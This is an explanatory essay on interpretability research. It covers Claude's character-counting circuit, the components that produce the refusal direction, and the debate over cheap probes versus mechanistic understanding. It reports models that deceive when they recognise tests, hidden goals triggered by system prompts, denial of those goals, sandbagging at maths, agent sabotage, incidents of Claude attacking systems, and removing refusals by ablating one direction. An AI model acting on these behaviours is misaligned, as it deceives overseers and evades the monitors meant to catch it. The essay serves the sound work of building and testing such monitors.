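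A linear probe can read the character count after layer 1 with an R² of 0.985, even though the count isn't stored along a straight line. When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activation vectors for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve that needed six dimensions to capture 95% of its variation.

Attention heads build most of this curve. The embeddings contain each token's length. In the first layer, several heads each attend to the last line break for a certain number of tokens, then gradually spread their attention over the tokens after it. The attention remaining on the line break therefore indicates roughly how many tokens the line contains so far. Each head converts this count into characters at about four per token, then corrects the estimate if the tokens it attends to are longer or shorter than average.

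As the character count rises, each head's output moves along a nearly straight line, but different heads respond at different counts, so their sum follows a curve. Suppose one head's output moves along one axis for the first ten characters, and another's moves along a second axis for the rest. Counts of 5, 10, 15 and 20 then give the points (5, 0), (10, 0), (10, 5) and (10, 10), which form a path with a corner. More heads produce a smoother curve. Five heads in the first layer predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and 11 heads in the first two layers reach 0.97.

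The curve is useful for the next step, in which other heads compare the count with the line width. A circle gives a simplified picture of how this works. If count i sits at angle iφ and width k at angle kφ, a head can rotate one of them by a fixed amount εφ and take the dot product:

score = cos((k − i − ε)φ)

This is largest when ε characters are left. If the count and the width were each a single number, the head could only multiply them, and the product would keep growing instead of peaking near the end of the line.

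Gurnee and colleagues found this rotation in the weights. In the residual stream, the directions for counts and widths had cosines of at most about 0.25. After the directions passed through the matrices that determine where one of these heads attends, the cosine was close to 1 for counts slightly below the width. That head alone would give similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, but several heads with different offsets together cover the whole range.

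Near the end of the network, the number of characters left on the line and the length of the next word lie in almost perpendicular subspaces. Adding the two vectors gives a point that depends on both numbers, and a flat boundary separates the points for words that fit from the points for words that don't. On real text, this boundary separated places with a line break from those without one, with an AUC of 0.91. The concept "the next word is too long" is linearly readable because earlier layers computed the two quantities and put them in directions that don't interfere.

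### Why the counting explanation is more complete

Gurnee and colleagues also tested the mechanism they described. When they replaced the six-dimensional part of the vector that represents the count with its average for a different count, this changed whether Claude predicted a line break. Deleting that part raised the loss substantially only where the next token was a line break.

The researchers also used the mechanism to find inputs on which it fails, which could not have been predicted from the probe's R². Some of the counting heads attend to the symbols "@@" in records of code changes, where they mark a new starting point. Inserting "@@" into the aluminum example drew the heads' attention away from the line break and disrupted the prediction, although the line's length stayed the same. The researchers tried 180 pairs of characters, and most had only a moderate effect. The few that greatly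 reduced the probability of a line break were mostly related to code, and a pair's effect correlated with how much of the heads' attention it drew away from the line break.

Two features of the task made this possible. The researchers could wrap any text at widths from 15 to 150 characters and always knew the true count, whereas nobody has an exact measure of toxicity. Claude also does the task well, which the researchers think makes its mechanism cleaner.

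Their first attempt used only probes and interventions, and it failed because they probed for quantities that the model doesn't represent separately. The features in the attribution graph then suggested that the count and the line width were distinct variables. Concept-Targeted Attribution stops at the list of features, but they went on to study the weights of individual heads, including what determines where each head attends.

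Gurnee and colleagues did not trace the whole computation. They set aside the MLPs because the attention heads affected the count about four times as much, and they didn't work out how Claude combines the widths of several earlier lines or handles words made of several tokens. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* found similar position features in openly available models, but noted that automatically generated descriptions of these features often missed their role in counting.

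### Where the refusal direction comes from

Refusal is harder to trace and matters more in practice. In many chat models, removing a single direction from the residual stream largely stops the model from refusing harmful requests. Researchers therefore know that the model uses this direction when it refuses, and several groups in 2026 have tried to trace what produces the direction.

*From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) scored 260,956 connections between a model's parts by how much they contribute to the refusal direction at layer 15. The model refused 95% of harmful prompts, about as often as usual, when only the top 3,000 connections kept their normal values, and 20% when the researchers disabled those 3,000. Restoring only the component along the refusal direction at each prompt token reversed 94% of the effect of disabling them, measured at the end of the prompt, so these connections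 seem to work mainly through that direction.

The researchers first removed the direction from every layer, then looked for connections that would restore it. A smaller graph of 699 connections reproduced almost all of the direction's value. They state that this doesn't explain how the direction normally forms from the input.

Other studies list the components that write to the direction, but their results differ on how concentrated those contributions are. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), the ten most important heads accounted for 45% of the attention heads' specific contribution, and it took 67 heads to reach 80%. MLPs supplied 38% of the total. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) found that in two models, one early attention component contributed more than many components 7 to 10 layers later.

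*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) looked for the attention heads that produce a direction shared by refusals due to ignorance and refusals due to harm. The heads were in the late layers of a Llama and a Qwen model but spread over the early and middle layers of a Gemma model. Different models may therefore build the direction differently. The studies also used different measures, which may explain some of the disagreement.

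Listing the components that write to the refusal direction explains only the last step. We would also need to know what makes an attention head write towards that direction for one request and not for another. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* offers a first clue by showing that the attention components tended to write at right angles to the direction, or against it, when the prompt was harmless. Ameisen and colleagues could trace Claude's general feature for harmful requests back to features for specific kinds of harm. But when they disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling, Claude still refused, and almost every node on the scrambled words was a correction. The graph therefore could not show where the refusal came from, even though this is the kind of case people would want explained.

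A probe's direction may also combine several features. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to break down the direction that separates declining to answer from answering wrongly, and found features for hedging, official language, politeness and apology. Only one feature, which produces the standard opening word of a refusal, accounted for the causal effect. A graph for the whole direction would mix the causes of the refusal with the causes of its polite tone.

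A refusal does not always arise in a single pass through the network. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) added a direction for harmfulness at layer 10 of a multilingual model. In one pass, this raised the score of the refusal token at that layer, but the effect faded within about two layers and was gone by the output. Adding the direction again for every token the model generated recovered about 65% of the refusal behaviour. An attribution graph covers the computation of one token, so for this model it would have to extend over the whole reply.

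## When does it matter that the mechanism is unknown?

Nobody can fully explain how a chat model arrives at a refusal, yet researchers can stop most refusals by removing one direction. They disagree about how much the missing explanation matters. In December 2025, Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had moved away from reverse-engineering whole networks. They now choose a safety problem, find a measurable proxy task, and try the simplest methods first, such as prompting, steering and probing. Critics reply that without knowing the mechanism, nobody can predict when a probe will fail.

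### The case for a cheap probe

The DeepMind team's main example is work by Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic. In 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, because it had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well when it did. When Lindsey's team subtracted a direction for test awareness from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8%. They didn't need to know how the model recognises a test to do this. Sparse autoencoders, which many researchers had hoped would supply cleaner directions, worked no better than the simple steering vector here.

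The DeepMind researchers had also expected a probe built from a few interpretable autoencoder features to work better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe, but this proved mostly false. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found a similar result for harmful text in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. They selected individual neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output. These neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For someone who only needs to detect harmful text, labelled examples seem to be more useful than an understanding of the model's parts.

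The DeepMind team don't want ambitious work to stop, and they would welcome a complicated method that beat the simple ones on a task that matters. They also point out the main danger of their own approach. A lie detector that responds only to explicit admissions such as "I should lie now" could do very well on a benchmark but still miss strategic deception.

### The case for the mechanism

Networks A and B compute exclusive-or in different ways, but no amount of testing on bits could have distinguished their outputs. People who build deception monitors have a similar problem, because they train on lies they know how to collect but need to catch lies that nobody has collected. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues warn in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that probes detect correlations rather than causal variables. A correlation that holds across a whole test set can still fail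 on later inputs.

Shone and Dunlap also found a case in which looking inside the models changed the conclusion. They examined public models whose developers had trained them to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. The models scored lower on questions testing that knowledge, so someone who looked only at the scores would have thought it was gone, but most of the training methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

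Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved in the same direction as DeepMind's. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey wrote that the team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into parts, but now favours work likely to help with safety within 18 months. One reason is that newer models, such as Claude Mythos 5.2, can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so monitors that read text may catch less. The team therefore wants monitors that read activations. It also wants to find the root causes of incidents, including attacks by Claude on real computer systems, and a probe's accuracy doesn't show what caused them. Complete explanation is no longer Anthropic's main goal, but the team still needs partial explanations. Barez and colleagues list the question of when mechanistic understanding is necessary among the field's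 open problems.

### How well deception probes work

Early deception probes were narrow. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) report in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that the probes raised false alarms on honest answers even in straightforward scenarios. A single universal probe raised AUC by only 0.032. Choosing the best probe for each type of deception would have raised it by 0.108, but that figure comes from choosing the probes after seeing the results. The pair of instructions used to produce the training examples accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance. *AgentDecept* (2026) also notes that lie detectors' performance varies with the setting and the type of lie.

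Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, tried to solve this with more data. They trained probes on 163,016 conversations, half of which contained a "knowing falsehood", a statement that the model has reason to believe is false. They labelled falsehoods rather than deception because deception usually involves an intention, and philosophers disagree about how to define deception. In the training data, the conversation itself usually shows whether a statement is a knowing falsehood, for instance when a tool reports one result and the assistant states another.

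Many of the conversations end with a question like "Did you answer accurately?" and a yes or no. That final answer is false if it is "yes" after a lie or "no" after an honest answer. This is another exclusive-or, so a linear probe can't get the label by adding up evidence about the earlier answer and the final word. The network has to combine the two before a linear probe can read the label.

The researchers then tested the probes on much longer tasks that agents carried out with software tools. Each agent had an ordinary job, and some were also told to complete a hidden side task. After every step, the researchers appended a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for "yes" and "no". The best probes reached an AUC of 0.987 on one set of tasks and 0.980 on another. The best monitors that read the agents' actions as text reached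 0.977 and 0.976, and cost far more to run.

The gap was wider when false alarms had to be rare. On Qwen3.5-397B, with alarms on 1% of innocent steps, the best probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage steps than a text monitor based on another large model, Kimi K3. But Hollinsworth and colleagues set the alarm threshold on the test data, and a deployed monitor would need one set beforehand. The long tasks also already produced false alarms when the appended question was too general.

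For most of the larger models, a linear probe averaged over several layers came within 0.05 AUC of a small transformer trained to do the same job. On Kimi K3, the linear probe reached only 0.89, compared with 0.98 for the transformer. The researchers ruled out one explanation, that Kimi K3 keeps its earlier reasoning in context, but the cause of the gap remains unknown.

Another test used lies that nobody could recognise from the text alone, because the same words are a lie from one model and honest from another. Some models had official Chinese positions on politically sensitive questions. Others were copies of a Qwen model trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. For these copies, the probe had to separate false denials of the model's own goal from honest denials of goals it didn't have.

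| Type of lie | AUC |
|---|---|
| Politically motivated falsehoods | at least 0.98, except in the smallest model |
| Denying a hidden goal, five of eight models | 0.90 to 0.997 |
| Denying a hidden goal, two models with gender-related goals | 0.81 and 0.83 |
| Denying the goal of underperforming at maths | 0.63 |

Earlier work by Cooney and colleagues had found probes ineffective at detecting denials of hidden goals. Broader data and larger probes solved most of the problem without any theory of how models represent lies, and performance on the agent tasks was still improving when the training data ran out. This is good evidence for the pragmatic approach. However, a simpler baseline, which compares the probabilities the model assigns to admitting and denying, did equally well on the hidden goals, with a median AUC of 0.913 against 0.908 for the transformer probe.

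### What tracing the score could add

Every agent that sabotaged its task had an instruction to do so in its context, while the text monitors saw neither the system prompt nor the agent's reasoning. The probe might partly detect the instruction. It can't detect only the instruction, because steps before the sabotage began counted as innocent even though the instruction was already there. But an agent that turned to sabotage by itself would have no such instruction, and the test scores don't show how much of the probe's signal would remain without it.

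Tracing the probe's score back to the input tokens, as Palit and colleagues did for toxicity, could help show what the probe detects. If most of the score came from the instruction, the probe would be detecting a proxy for sabotage. If it came from a comparison between the user's request and the agent's actions, we would have reason to expect the probe to work on unprompted sabotage too.

A probe that works under one system prompt can also fail under another. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained one of the models with hidden goals to steer questions about computer chips towards Bird Labs, a fictional company, but only when the system prompt described the user as an enterprise customer. For these customers, the probe caught 94% of the false denials, with false alarms on 2% of honest ones. When the prompt described a free-tier user, the probe caught 2%, no better than chance at that threshold.

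The researchers suggest that the persona the model adopts for free users does not "believe" it has a hidden goal. If so, the probe would be correct, but an audit based on it would still miss the goal. The model trained to underperform at maths may be similar, since the AUC rose from 0.63 to 0.93 once the conversation contained an example of the hidden behaviour. If researchers knew how the system prompt activates a goal, they could monitor when the goal becomes active instead of waiting for the model to lie about it.

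### Directions that reverse during a conversation

Roles can also reverse a probe's answers. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, a Google model. They wrote yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and gave the model each question with both possible answers. They then trained a linear probe to separate factual from non-factual answers, using the residual stream at the word "yes" or "no". To summarise the result for a set of questions, they added up

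margin = Σ (w·h_factual − w·h_non-factual)

A positive margin means the probe tends to score the factual answer higher. In an invented example, the probe gives a factual "no" a score of 3 and a false "yes" a score of −2, so the question adds 5 to the margin. If a conversation changes these scores to −1 and 2, the question adds −3 instead.

Such a reversal is easy to produce. Lampinen and colleagues told the model that it was "opposite day" and added two questions with reversed answers. The probe then scored false answers above true ones, and a similar probe for ethics reversed too. These probes may have learned only which answer the model was supposed to give. To find a direction that didn't depend on this instruction, they added opposite-day examples with factually correct labels to the probe's training data.

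But this direction reversed in two other conversations. In one, previously published by other researchers, a chatbot discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The researchers replayed both conversations as if Gemma had written them, though it had not. The margin for general questions stayed roughly the same, while the margin for questions about the conversation's topic became negative. This roughly corresponds to a parallelism score below zero, where a transferred probe is wrong more often than right.

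Gemma's own answers changed in the same way:

| Questions | Correct with no conversation (%) | Correct after the conversation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 95.0 |
| Its own consciousness | 86.4 | 36.4 |
| Chakras | 77.8 | 0 |

A lie detector built on this direction would therefore have agreed with the false claims about chakras.

Further experiments rule out several simple explanations. The reversal appeared at nearly every layer where the probe worked, so it isn't specific to one layer. It also happened when Gemma held the consciousness conversation itself, so it doesn't depend on replaying someone else's words. Unusual content alone has a much weaker effect, since the margin barely moved after Gemma appeared to write a story about a civilisation inside the sun. The model hadn't permanently lost its knowledge either. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were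 conscious, the representations changed back and forth depending on which side was being argued. The reversals were somewhat weaker in a smaller 12-billion-parameter Gemma, and a 4-billion-parameter one changed little.

Lampinen and colleagues think the model's representations adapt to the role it is playing. They tested few conversations and read the activations after the answer, so they could not easily test whether the model uses this direction. They also did not establish how the change happens.

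At least two mechanisms would fit. The direction may represent whatever the current role would affirm, in which case its meaning never changed and the label "factual" was wrong from the start. Or the model may still separate fact from falsehood along another direction that the probe missed. Training a probe on many such conversations, with labels based on the facts, would help decide between them.

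Othello-GPT is a precedent for the role explanation. Its black-and-white probe also reversed depending on whose turn it was, and Nanda found the reason by examining a single neuron. Collecting more positions would have revealed the reversal, but not the variable that explained it.

The effect of steering can also reverse. Lampinen and colleagues used a separate direction, taken from the activations just before the answer. With no earlier conversation, adding it pushed Gemma towards "yes". After the chakras conversation, it pushed Gemma towards "no" on questions about chakras, but after the consciousness conversation it had roughly its usual effect. If the model computes facts and role separately before combining them, researchers could intervene on the facts before that step. They don't yet know whether that step exists or, if it does, where it is.

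### Explanations can be wrong too

A pragmatist can answer that these benefits come only from correct explanations. Most existing explanations are partial, and some have failed when tested. Maar's list of rules for flipping Othello discs did not account for the flips in most layers. Cross-layer transcoders can place features at the wrong depth. When Claude refused a disguised request for malware, its attribution graph could not show why. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of mechanistic interpretability. A wrong explanation could do more harm than none if someone stopped testing because of it.

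Explanations are also hard to transfer between models. Researchers may have to trace a mechanism again in every new model, and the heads that produce refusal seem to sit at different depths in Llama, Qwen and Gemma. Test data are easier to reuse. Hollinsworth and colleagues chose falsehoods that are evident from the conversation itself, partly because the same labels then work for every model, although the probe must be retrained for each one.

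Testing also gives a limited guarantee. If a probe makes no mistakes on n independent test cases, its true error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so 3,000 cases without a mistake put it below 0.1%. This guarantee holds only for inputs drawn from the same distribution as the test cases. In Gemma, testing thousands of general questions would have revealed few errors, even after the chakras conversation. Lampinen and colleagues found the reversal without knowing the mechanism, but only because they thought to test questions about the conversation itself.

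Knowing the mechanism can help researchers decide what to test. Gurnee and colleagues knew which heads in Claude count characters and what those heads attend to, and this led them to the symbols that disrupt the count. A less complete analysis can sometimes be enough. Rane and colleagues compared a skin-cancer classifier that had learned to rely on a microscope-lens artifact with one that had not. The artifact was present in the early layers of both networks, because it was visible in the pictures, but in the later layers it faded from the network that did not rely on it and remained prominent in the other through to the output. They found this by measuring how much of each layer's variation the artifact explained, without tracing any circuit. Ordinary probes showed only subtle and inconsistent differences between the two networks.

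For a monitor that watches ordinary use, broad testing can probably provide the same assurance as finding the mechanism with less work, as long as someone keeps checking that the traffic still resembles the tests. Testing is much weaker evidence that a model has no hidden goal, because the goal may appear only under a condition that nobody has tried. A tester who never wrote "enterprise customer" in the system prompt could try any number of other prompts and still wrongly conclude that the Bird Labs model has no hidden goal.
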